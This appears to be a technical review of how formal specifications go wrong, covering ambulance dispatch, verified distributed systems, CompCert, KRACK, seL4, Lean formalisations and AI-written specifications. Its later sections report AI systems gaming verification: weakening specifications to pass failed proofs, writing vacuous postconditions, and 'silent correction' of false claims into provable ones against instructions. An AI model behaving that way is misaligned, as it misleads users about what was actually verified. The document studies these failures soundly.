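| The crew takes another ambulance | Crews at the station do not always use the allocated vehicle | Several, described below |

The facts in the middle column are short, and people at the ambulance service must have known most of them. The service's original system had even divided the city into areas, a practice that the failed system abandoned and the redesign restored.

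The last obstacle shows how much choice can remain after a specifier has found a problem:

- **Change the goal.** The order does not name an ambulance, and the crew chooses one.
- **Change the domain.** The printed order leaves out the location, which appears only on the terminal inside the allocated ambulance. Crews would then have to use that ambulance, but the arrangement would be risky if terminals often broke down.
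- **Change what people and the software do afterwards.** The crew tells the radio operator which ambulance it took, and the operator updates the record.

Logic can confirm that each change deals with the obstacle. It cannot say whether crews should be free to choose their vehicles.

### How well does obstacle analysis work?

The specifier need not know the domain well at the start, because step 3 is a question to put to an expert: "What has to be true for the ambulance to arrive on time?" Van Lamsweerde and Letier also provide general prompts. For instance, if someone needs information to meet a goal, the specifier should ask whether it could be missing, late, wrong, out of date, forgotten or confused with something else. Like the checklist that Rushby describes, these prompts help specifiers apply experience from earlier systems to new ones.

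For two of the London goals, van Lamsweerde and Letier list about 35 obstacles and match eight of them to problems that occurred in 1992. They report that their obstacles covered the problems in both failures, as well as many that could have happened but did not. Because they reconstructed the goals from the inquiry report, which also describes the failures, this shows that the method can express what went wrong, but not that a team in 1991 would have predicted it.

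A second comparison used a system for scheduling meetings. Colin Potts, who introduced the idea of obstacles, had found 17 informally by exploring scenarios. The formal techniques produced all 17 and about a dozen more. This tests thoroughness better than the first comparison did, but van Lamsweerde and Letier ran it themselves and could see Potts's list. Neither comparison measured how long the analysis took or whether it led to a better system.

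Finding an obstacle also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. The London inquiry found that managers had ignored or rejected advice from many outside sources about the tight timetable and the risks of such an ambitious system. They might have treated a longer list of obstacles the same way.

### Does the search for obstacles end?

Van Lamsweerde and Letier define a set of obstacles as domain-complete if the goal must succeed whenever none of them occurs, given the domain knowledge D. For obstacles O₁ to Oₙ, this means that

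¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ and D together imply the goal.

A specifier can always complete a list of obstacles by adding "the goal fails although nothing else on this list has happened". This makes the list complete by logic alone, but the added item doesn't identify what might go wrong. To remove it, the specifier must know that no other cause exists. For Jackson's landing aircraft, the list might be retracted wheels, blocked wheels and aquaplaning. Without the added item, this list is complete only if D includes the claim that nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. The search for obstacles cannot establish that claim, so someone has to judge whether it is true.

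In practice, specifiers stop searching for obstacles because continuing would take too much effort. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend an exhaustive search for goals about safety and security, and less effort for others. Specifiers can stop looking for an obstacle's causes once they have a good remedy. For example, a team can plan for wrong ambulance positions without knowing why the tracking equipment might report them. The whole search can stop when the remaining obstacles are acceptable, which requires estimates of their likelihood and severity. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde say that existing techniques gave little support for such estimates, and they add probabilities to the goal model in *Assessing requirements-related risks through probabilistic goals and obstacles* (2013). Probabilities help a team rank the obstacles it has listed, but the team can easily underestimate the total risk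 if it has missed some.

Some remedies work even for causes that nobody has thought of. Van Lamsweerde and Letier propose that if an ambulance does not respond to an order, the system should alert someone and send another ambulance. This works whether the first crew missed the message, the radio failed or something unforeseen happened. The specifier needs to know only that orders sometimes go unanswered and that the system can detect when they do. The remedy can still fail, for example if no other ambulance is nearby.

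### Where requirements errors arise and what they cost

The best-known evidence on where dangerous errors come from is Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, which studied software errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. It classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. These errors arose most often because the documented requirements differed from what the spacecraft needed, or because developers misunderstood how the software interacted with the rest of the system. In the framework's terms, both causes are largely failures to get R, D or the interface right.

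The figures do not show what share of all software errors begin in the requirements. Programmers catch many coding mistakes in earlier tests of individual components, so requirements errors probably make up a larger share of the errors that remain by system testing. The engineers found all these errors before any could do harm in flight, which counts in favour of thorough testing.

Estimates of cost are less reliable. Van Lamsweerde (2003), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, quotes Barry Boehm's 1981 figure that correcting a mistake late can cost up to 200 times as much as correcting it early. This figure is decades old and is an upper limit rather than an average. The difference is probably much smaller for a website that its owner can update in minutes than for a device that its maker has to recall.

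Preventing errors also takes a lot of work. At the 2025 seminar on specification engineering that Chechik and colleagues describe, Zave reported that 62% of the code in a large Alloy model of network architecture existed only for validation. This figure comes from one unusually careful specifier's model, so it is better evidence of how much work thorough validation can take than of how much most projects do.

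If requirements are still changing, a full formal specification may be out of date before anyone finishes it. Easterbrook and Callahan faced this problem on the International Space Station, which had more than 45 flight computers and an estimated 1.1 million lines of flight code. They worked with an independent team that checked the developers' requirements. The developers kept revising their documents during this work, so a slow analysis could describe problems in a draft they had already replaced. The team also had to translate each new draft into formal notation and trace every fault in the formal version back to the English text before reporting it.

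Easterbrook and Callahan used what they call lightweight formal methods. They formalised only the requirements they wanted to check, built just enough of a model to test a few properties, and treated the result as disposable. They concluded that further analysis was a waste of effort until the developers had fixed the major problems. They did not solve the problem of keeping the formal and English versions in agreement. Their report is persuasive that changing drafts are difficult to work with, but it covers a small part of one project and does not measure whether the checks improved the final software.

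A working group at the 2025 seminar considered why specifiers do not do more of this work. Its members thought courses teach too little validation and many engineers undervalue domain modelling. They also noted that validation methods are often specific to one domain. In engineering fields based on physics, known laws limit what a correct model can look like, but specifiers rarely have a comparable framework to reuse. The group added that researchers have no shared definition of a high-quality specification.

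### Wants that form late

Even a careful interviewer can't record every preference, because people often form preferences only when they see a system or when somebody asks about a case they had not considered. At the 2025 seminar, Mauricio Castillo-Effen described formalisation as a design process in which people gradually reduce their uncertainty, drawing on context they have not written down and reformulating the problem as they go. Castillo-Effen questioned the common view of formalisation as translation, which assumes that the informal requirements already contain the information needed.

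The best response is to show people something early and revise it. The London inquiry criticised the decision to introduce the whole dispatch system at once and recommended that any successor be introduced in stages. The same approach can help with formal specifications. Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert described to the seminar an exploratory study in which participants developed specifications for automatic synthesis in two ways, from modules and incrementally. The modular approach made planning easier and debugging faster, but the incremental approach made specifications easier to validate along the way.

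Specifiers who work in steps still need to think about cases that users have not seen. One of the seminar's groups discussed "vibe coding", where someone repeatedly prompts an AI system until they like the program it produces, and took the specification to be the history of prompts and feedback. The user's acceptance is good evidence about the behaviour they tried, but much weaker evidence about a rare failure they never saw.

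### Wants that conflict

People may want incompatible things, and the conflict may appear only in certain situations. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call goals divergent if some condition would make them logically inconsistent. In London, managers wanted the system to decide which ambulance to send, while staff still tried to keep some flexibility. These wishes conflict only when a crew prefers a different vehicle from the one the system has chosen. A specifier who finds that condition can discuss it with both sides before the system is in use.

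Sometimes a different design satisfies everyone. If managers only need to know which ambulance is on its way, crews could choose a vehicle and report their choice. To find such a design, the specifier has to ask why each side wants what it does, and building a goal model encourages this.

It also helps to write down each person's view separately. Easterbrook and Callahan first tried to formalise the space station requirement together. They found that comparing separate versions revealed their differences more effectively, and they could then discuss these one at a time. They saw this as support for an earlier hypothesis that people negotiate conflicts better if they start from a precise description of each viewpoint. But they disagreed about what a sentence meant, and they all wanted to find the intended meaning. When interests conflict, a precise description may make the conflict clearer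 without bringing the two sides closer, and then someone with authority has to decide whose wishes prevail.

### Wants and facts that change

A specification that is right when the system goes into service can be wrong a few years later. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) argue in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers continue to discover requirements for many complex systems during and after deployment.

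*Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, a small study by Lutz and Mikulski, examined changes to spacecraft software requirements that followed unexpected events after launch. The cases came from an institutional database of anomaly reports on seven spacecraft, including Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor and Cassini/Huygens (Lutz and Mikulski 2003). Lutz and Mikulski were surprised to find that the changes rarely corrected requirements that had been wrong. Most were new requirements for handling rare events or compensating for hardware that had failed or had limitations.

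These results do not conflict with Lutz's earlier study, because testing had already exposed many of the wrong requirements before launch. They also suggest that D can change more than R. A mission's scientific aims may stay the same while its antenna or tape recorder deteriorates. The results provide little evidence about systems such as office software, where users' wishes may change faster than the equipment.

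Specifiers can keep a record of the goals as well as the requirements derived from them. Van Lamsweerde and Letier cite research showing that goals are generally more stable than requirements. For example, the goal of getting an ambulance to a patient quickly can stay the same when the radio equipment changes, and specifiers can use the goal model to find which assumptions and requirements to recheck.

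Software can also monitor whether assumptions hold while a system is running. Van Lamsweerde and Letier mention research on detecting departures from requirements and assumptions this way and adjusting the system to deal with them. In London, software could have compared each ambulance's reported status with its movements and warned staff when the two didn't match. This would have detected a false assumption without anyone predicting its cause, but a specifier would first have had to recognise that accurate status reports were an assumption.

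## What has turned out to be wrong with the specifications of verified systems?

A system can have a valid proof and still disappoint the people who use it. When that happens, the fault lies in one of three places:

- The specification is wrong or too weak, so a faulty program can satisfy it.
- An assumption about the environment is false, as it was at Warsaw.
- A part that nobody verified has a bug. It might be the code that connects a verified program to the network, or the tool that checks the proof.

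A wrong specification or a false assumption is a failure of validation, but a bug in an unverified part is not, because the code may fail to meet a correct specification.

The cases below show which faults occur in verified systems, and two of the studies searched widely enough to show where faults are common or rare. The cases do not give a failure rate, since most came to light because somebody looked for bugs or something had gone wrong, and nobody knows how many verified systems run without known faults.

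### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of its data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The servers stay in agreement by following a set of rules called a protocol, and such protocols are notoriously hard to implement correctly.

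The researchers read the code and the specifications, guessed which assumptions might be false, and tested their guesses. One of their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and made calls to the operating system fail. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Number | What it could cause |
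|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A faulty program passes verification |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports success for a faulty program, or cannot run |
| Shim layer (unverified code between the verified program and the network or disk) | 11 | Crashes, lost data or wrong results |
| Protocol | 0 | – |

One bug was that IronFleet's specification did not require servers to ignore repeated requests. If a client asks the server to add 1 to a counter, gets no reply, and sends the request again, a server that carries out both requests will add 2. IronFleet's servers did ignore repeated requests, but Fonseca and colleagues switched this feature off by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification. They also proved from the specification that a single operation could take the counter to any value.

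IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug. The specification was meant to guarantee linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like one machine handling one request at a time. The developers did not understand this to include ignoring repeated requests, which the application could do for itself. Fonseca and colleagues count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect repeats to be ignored. The disagreement is about what users of the library expect. The weak specification did no harm in practice, since the programmers had written the code to ignore repeats anyway.

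The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. One client stores a photo and then a post announcing it, and a second client that sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The test was supposed to check for the photo, but after confirming that the post read "Uploaded", it checked that the post was not empty. That check could never fail, which makes it a case of vacuity, and a tool could have flagged it without any information about photos.

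The bugs in the shim layer came from mismatches between what the verified code expected and what the shim provided. Four examples show the range:

| System | What the code relied on | What can happen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | Every entry in the log on disk is complete | A crash interrupts a write | The server crashes each time it tries to recover |
| Verdi | A packet can be any size | A server that has fallen about 2,500 requests behind needs a very large update | The leading server stops answering clients |
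| Verdi | Memory for nested function calls never runs out | A server falls more than 500,000 requests behind | The leading server crashes |
| Chapar | The network delivers each packet once | The network duplicates a packet | An old update overwrites a newer one |

These are sometimes hard to sort. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, duplicate and reorder packets. One could call the assumption false or say that the shim should have made it true. The developers replied that Chapar's guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes. They suggested fixes including abandoning UDP, which would change the environment, and modelling reordered packets, which would change the assumption. The memory bug is hard to sort for a different reason, which is that the function that crashed came from verified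 code, but the proof did not cover memory at all.

A specifier could have avoided most of the shim bugs by understanding how networks, disks and memory behave, without needing to know what users wanted to store. To avoid the IronFleet omission, however, a specifier would have had to know what applications expect from the library.

The most encouraging result for verification is that Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified prototypes, despite searching for them specifically in a study that took more than eight months. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems. They warn against comparing total numbers of bugs, since the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. Three prototypes are also a small sample. Still, IronFleet had the fewest unverified components of the three and no shim bugs, which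 fits the idea that proofs prevent bugs in the parts of a system they cover.

*Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) describes the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found as being in formal specifications and proofs. But Fonseca and colleagues counted only two of the 16 as specification bugs, and they report no invalid proof.

A similar gap appears when programmers implement a formally specified protocol by hand. Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, has a formal specification, but Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* points out that the code is only as good as the programmers' assumptions. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though it also says that programmers who started without a formal specification would produce many more bugs. Bugs in these hand-written implementations are not failures of validation, because nobody had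 proved that the code met the specification.

The mismatch can also arise in a model of existing code. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) mentions an AI-written model of ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates servers. The model kept outdated votes that the real code overwrites. A proof about this model could be valid and still not apply to ZooKeeper.

### A compiler that was hard to break

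Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, provide the strongest evidence that verification works where it applies. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared their outputs. If one version's output differed from the rest, the compiler that produced it was probably wrong. The comparison requires each program to have a single correct result, so Csmith avoids the 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined.

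Over three years, they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 teams of compiler developers. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the meaning of the program. The first error they found in it concerned this expression:

−1 <= (1 && x)

The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true, but the code CompCert generated evaluated it as false. This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unverified front end, the part that reads the source code. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the front end.

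Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction containing the number −44,432, but the instruction has only 16 bits for that number, which can hold −32,768 to 32,767. The description omitted this limit, so the proof was valid only for a processor without it. In the Jackson/Zave framework, the omission was incomplete domain knowledge. The developers had assumed that the next tool in the chain would reject such numbers, and it did, so no faulty program resulted.

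Yang and colleagues found no errors in CompCert's middle stages, which transform and optimise the program. Every other compiler they tested had such errors. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one for which Csmith could not find wrong output, after about six years of processor time.

This is impressive, but Csmith generated no programs with floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, for example. Compilers are also unusually easy to validate, because a written standard describes what they should do and their results can be checked against those of other compilers.

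Csmith later also found cases where CompCert stopped with an internal error, according to a CompCert developer's reply to Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*. These failures do not contradict the proof, which covers only programs that CompCert compiles successfully. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the same theorem. Users want a compiler that compiles their programs, but the developers had to test for that separately.

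### Wi-Fi encryption

WPA2 is a security protocol that protects Wi-Fi traffic. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK, an attack that can expose traffic without revealing the key. It works as follows:

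1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and starts to encrypt packets. It combines the key with a packet number, which must never repeat while the key is in use.
2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key again and resets the packet number to its starting value.
4. The device encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

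The key and the packet number together determine a string of bits, K. The device encrypts a message m by combining it with K using exclusive-or (⊕), which gives m ⊕ K. If two messages share the same K, the attacker can combine the encrypted versions and K cancels out:

(m₁ ⊕ K) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ K) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

An attacker who knows or can guess m₁ can then work out m₂.

The earlier proofs did not model how a device installs the key or what happens when packet numbers repeat. Their theorems remained true, because the key stayed secret and both sides had the right identity. But users want their traffic to be private. That follows from the key's secrecy only if encrypting with a secret key hides the message, which it does not do when packet numbers repeat.

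*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* examines whether attacks like KRACK violate a required property or show that the required properties are insufficient. KRACK shows that the properties established by the earlier proofs were insufficient. The failure was therefore one of validation, and better programming to the same properties would not have prevented it.

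Cryptographers already knew that repeating a packet number was dangerous, but it was hard to notice that WPA2 allowed it. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, published in 2020, notes that the protocol's specification runs to more than 3,000 pages and that its mechanisms interact in subtle ways. The paper presents the first formal model detailed enough to detect KRACK, covering the handshake, data encryption, a sleep mode and the interactions between them. The researchers proved that the patched protocol protects its keys. The work took about 12 person-months, much of it spent understanding the standard.

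### How seL4's developers publish their assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system, with a machine-checked proof that about 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. Its developers also publish a list of what could still go wrong. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives seven assumptions, which come to this:

| What the proofs assume | Where a fault would lie |
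|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (for ARM processors) are correct | Unverified part |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel correctly | Unverified part |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | Environment |
| The code that manages caches and address translation is correct and does not affect the kernel's behaviour | Unverified part or environment |
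| The developers have identified all the conditions for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs | Environment |
| Other devices with direct access to memory do not overwrite the kernel | Environment |
| The hardware model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Environment |

The last assumption matters only for the proof of confidentiality, and the developers say it is false. An attacker may learn secrets from how long operations take, and the model does not include timing. The proof is still valid, but it covers only the channels in the model. Because of the assumption about devices, anyone who builds a system with seL4 must verify the drivers of such devices or do without the devices.

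The developers think these assumptions are much more likely to cause problems than a mistake in the proof. Reviewers can use a list like this to see where to look, but it can include only the assumptions that its writers have noticed. The developers acknowledge that the proof does not ensure that their conditions about memory are complete.

The list also omits the assumption that the specification is what users want. The seL4 developers have partly addressed this by proving security properties, such as confidentiality, which serve as sanity checks on the specification. Whether those properties are enough depends on what someone uses seL4 for.

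*Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties they verified and what they trusted. Readers used to assume that nobody would spend years proving something trivial, because researchers' reputations were at stake. That assumption is weaker now that AI systems can produce proofs with little effort.

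### Mathematical statements

When people formalize an open problem in pure mathematics, the main error they can make is writing a formal statement that doesn't match the informal one, and this still happens often enough to matter. They can't be wrong about a physical environment, because the problem involves no sensors or networks.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection, started at Google DeepMind, of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. About 1,600 of them are open problems. Contributors have found and fixed 291 unfaithful statements:

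| Origin of the error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone mistranslated a clear statement | 252 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 | A question meant only for sufficiently large numbers |
| The source was not as intended | 16 | A paper left out "at most" |

One mistranslation concerned polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 3x² + x + 5. The formal definition required the coefficient of every power of x to be odd, but in Lean this polynomial's coefficients for x³, x⁴ and all higher powers are 0, which is even. No polynomial could meet the definition, so any claim about "every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been vacuously true.

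AI systems are good at finding such slips because they search for any proof that works. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* (2025) describes several cases involving Aristotle, an AI system that writes proofs in Lean. In one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, someone had typed m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0, and Aristotle found a counterexample that exploited the typo. In another, the real counterexample needed a parameter of 212, but Aristotle found a trivial one with values like 2 because the original conjecture depended on a condition that was never quite stated.

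The best-known case is Erdős Problem 124. In November 2025, Alexeev ran Aristotle overnight on several open problems, and it proved this one. In a Lean forum thread about the proof, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was correct. The statement contained an unintended extra condition, but Aristotle's proof had not used it.

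The bigger problem was in the source. Erdős and three colleagues published a conjecture in 1996, and Erdős later restated it with different conditions, apparently without noticing that this made it easy. Aristotle proved the later version, which is probably not what Erdős meant to ask. The earlier version still appeared to be open when Alexeev wrote.

Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, had to work out the most sensible version of those that were ambiguous or unclear. Erdős died in 1996, so Bloom could not ask him what he meant. Choosing these versions took knowledge of what mathematicians find interesting, whereas someone who knows Lean can fix most translation errors by comparing the formal statement with the source.

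AI systems can also make the kind of mistake that leads to a trivial proof. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which an AI system had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the false claim became provable. A routine check for contradictory preconditions would have caught this.

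*Formal Conjectures* also reports an audit of a fixed set of 100 statements, at least 14 of which were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Four were impossible to prove as written, and only three were weaker than intended. This error rate applies only to that set, which contained solved problems and simple test statements but no open problems.

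The project's contributors now regularly run AI provers on the whole collection and inspect any proof or disproof by hand. They also prove simple facts about new definitions, much as Rushby recommends challenging a specification. In 2026, formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial maps. OpenAI also used the collection's statement of the Navier–Stokes problem for its proof, with only minor technical changes. In both cases, other people had written the statement in advance, so whoever produced the proof had no opportunity to weaken the statement.

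## Can AI systems write and check specifications for people?

In the Jacobian and Navier–Stokes cases, people had written the formal statement before anyone proved it. Most software has no formal specification, so AI systems increasingly write one along with the program and the proof.

The specification has become the bottleneck because proofs now take much less work. Verifying a real program used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes using the AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs ran to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) mentions an open-source prover that solves every problem in PutnamBench,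 a set of formalised problems from a university mathematics competition. Kleppmann argues in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if an AI system writes nonsense in a proof, because a small proof checker will reject it. But the checker takes the specification as given, so it doesn't protect against a wrong specification.

A typical pipeline works like this:

1. A user describes a program in English.
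2. A model writes a formal specification.
3. A model writes the program.
4. A model writes a proof, and a verifier checks it. If the verifier rejects the proof, the model revises its work and tries again.

The same model may carry out steps 2 to 4. If it misreads the request in step 2, the program and the proof will both follow the misreading. If it is also allowed to change the specification in step 4, it can get past a failed proof by weakening the requirements.

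### What it means when a verifier accepts

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions about an AI-written program:

- Does the verifier accept it?
- Does its postcondition refer to the separately written specification?
- Does that specification capture what the user asked for?

Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. The separate specification defines a condition called MaxCorrect. If the program has no postcondition, the verifier never compares it with MaxCorrect and may accept it after only routine checks, such as whether it terminates. If the postcondition includes MaxCorrect, but MaxCorrect only requires that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for [5,3,7] passes the first two checks and fails the third.

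Vempaty and colleagues reproduced another team's pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples. Only 5.3% of the accepted samples had any postcondition, and 1.9% had one that referred to the separate specification. On two other sets of tasks, 2.7% and 2.3% of accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to the specification.

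The prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied from the original pipeline, may explain much of this. Its example has no postcondition, only test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks when the program runs. They also warn that a missing reference does not make a postcondition vacuous. For example, a program that doubles a number might have the postcondition that the result is twice the input, which is meaningful but fails their check. The result is therefore weak evidence about what Claude can do. It is still strong evidence that an acceptance rate can mislead, because the verifier had no postcondition to check in about 95% of the accepted samples.

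The study's own pipeline, which also uses Claude Opus 4.7, rejects any program whose postcondition does not refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust programming tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could mistakes in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust, and the study did not separate these causes.

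Testing a program also cannot expose a weak specification if the program is correct. Vempaty and colleagues therefore applied stricter checks to the 1,316 samples from the second set that had passed both the verifier and the hidden tests. One check was whether the postcondition accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 samples, or 41%, passed every check.

### Testing specifications on contest problems

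In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write specifications for 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. The specifications were preconditions and postconditions for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The agents could try their drafts on sample cases before submitting them. The researchers then ran each specification on hidden tests, including "hacks", inputs that contestants devised to break each other's programs.

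They illustrate the possible faults with a simpler task, which is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if it is absent:

| Faulty specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list [10,20,20,20,30] |
| The precondition checks only the list's length | It accepts the unsorted list [3,2,3] |
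| The postcondition allows only positions in the list | It rejects −1 when the number sought is 24 and the list is [10,20,20,20,30] |
| The postcondition accepts any position that holds the number | For 20 in the same list, it accepts position 3, though the first 20 is at position 1 |

The faults in the first and last rows are the dangerous ones, because they let a bad program pass verification. With the precondition in the first row, a program could do anything with a list that contains duplicates and still pass. Someone would probably notice the other two faults, because they would make a correct program fail.

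Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%, and open-source models for 21.5% to 25.5%. Models often failed to write correct specifications for problems they could solve with a correct program. One likely reason is that a program needs to produce only one right answer, while a specification has to judge every possible answer. Agarwal and colleagues also found that scores fell steadily as they increased the number and variety of tests, so even 77.8% may be too high.

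*VerusEval* (2026), a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It evaluated 13,716 outputs from five language models on 762 tasks. Only 42.3% of the outputs that the Verus verifier accepted completed three further checks of the specification's meaning without a warning. Input-output tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted outputs. A tool could prove only 63.2% of those that passed the tests equivalent to the intended specification. Some of the rest may also be right, because failing to prove that two formulas are equivalent does not show that they differ.

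Most of these faults are errors of meaning, which a purely formal check will often miss. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which used a different verifier, found that models often wrote specifications that did not compile or were too weak for the proof to succeed. Only a small fraction were self-contradictory.

### Translating mathematics

In autoformalisation, an AI system translates informal mathematics into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it means the same as the original. Lean checks that a statement is well formed, but it cannot check that the translation is faithful.

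*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that every continuous function f on a compact set K attains its maximum. A faithful translation, for a non-empty K, is

∃x ∈ K, ∀y ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

This says that one point x does at least as well as every other point. Swapping the first two parts gives

∀y ∈ K, ∃x ∈ K, f(y) ≤ f(x)

This is true of every function, because x can be y itself. Lean accepts both versions. It also accepts a version without the condition that K is non-empty, which is false because an empty set has no points. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of one system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

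Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, tested AI translation into Lean on 227 statements from university textbooks, most of them for undergraduates. They counted a translation as acceptable if it compiled and two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2 produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% were acceptable. Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that had compiled but that the judges had rejected. A majority confirmed that 54 of them, covering nearly a quarter of the 227 statements, had the wrong meaning.

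Newer models do far better. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of their translations accepted at the first attempt, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2. The judge rejected 54 of their translations that compiled, but a further review found real errors in only four. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it helped grade its own work. However, Lean proved that nine pairs of translations that the judge had graded differently were equivalent, so the judge was sometimes inconsistent. For textbook mathematics, mistranslation seems to have gone from common to rare within a few model generations.

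### Correcting a claim without saying so

Most tests of autoformalisation use true statements. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) also tested false ones. They took steps from mathematical arguments, altered them to make them false, and asked eight systems to translate both versions. If a prover could then prove the translation of a false step, the system had changed the step's meaning.

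The claim about 3ˣ = 5 in the previous section is one of their examples. Kimina, a model trained specially for autoformalisation, translated it. Kimina treated x as a real number in the correct version of the step, where 3ˣ⁺² is 45. In the false version, where 51 replaces 45, it declared x to be a natural number, which made the false step provable.

Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". All four specialised systems (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) did it often, and those that were better at translating correct steps did it more. The four general-purpose models (Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7) did it significantly less. The method cannot detect every unfaithful translation. For example, it misses cases where a system translates one false claim into a different false claim, because the prover will not prove either.

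*LeanSide* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a tool that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that the tool translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Some students' mistakes prevented the Lean statement from compiling. The tool then revised the statement until it compiled, which removed the mistake, even though its prompt said to preserve the student's meaning when it was wrong.

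The same behaviour would be harmful in a tool for writing specifications. Users sometimes ask for things that are impossible or contradictory, and a faithful translation lets a solver detect this. If the request contains an obvious typo, the user may well want the model to correct it, but they need to know that it did.

### Modelling systems that already exist

Engineers also write formal models of existing systems to look for bugs. They can determine whether such a model is right by checking it against the code, so they don't have to guess what users want. *SysMoBench* (2025) is a benchmark for this task in TLA+. SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* reports how newer LLMs did on the benchmark's eleven systems.

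When asked for a specification of Etcd, a program that implements the Raft protocol, Claude produced one that passed the syntax check and ran in the model checker, but it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper. To detect this kind of recitation, the benchmark compares each AI-written specification with recordings of the real system. It cuts a recording into steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, and checks whether the specification allows each step.

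The leading models scored close to 100% on syntax but averaged about 46% on matching the real system and 41% on satisfying its key properties. Scores on the key properties ranged from 16% for the weakest model to 81% for Gemini 3.1. Models did well on simple locks but badly on complicated distributed systems.

When Claude Sonnet modeled ZooKeeper's procedure for electing a leader, it left out states that the real system enters in every election. Servers number each round of an election. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real code moves the server to round 2 and then handles the message. Claude's model let a server handle a message only if the message's round was no later than the server's own. Any check of the model would also have missed the states it left out.

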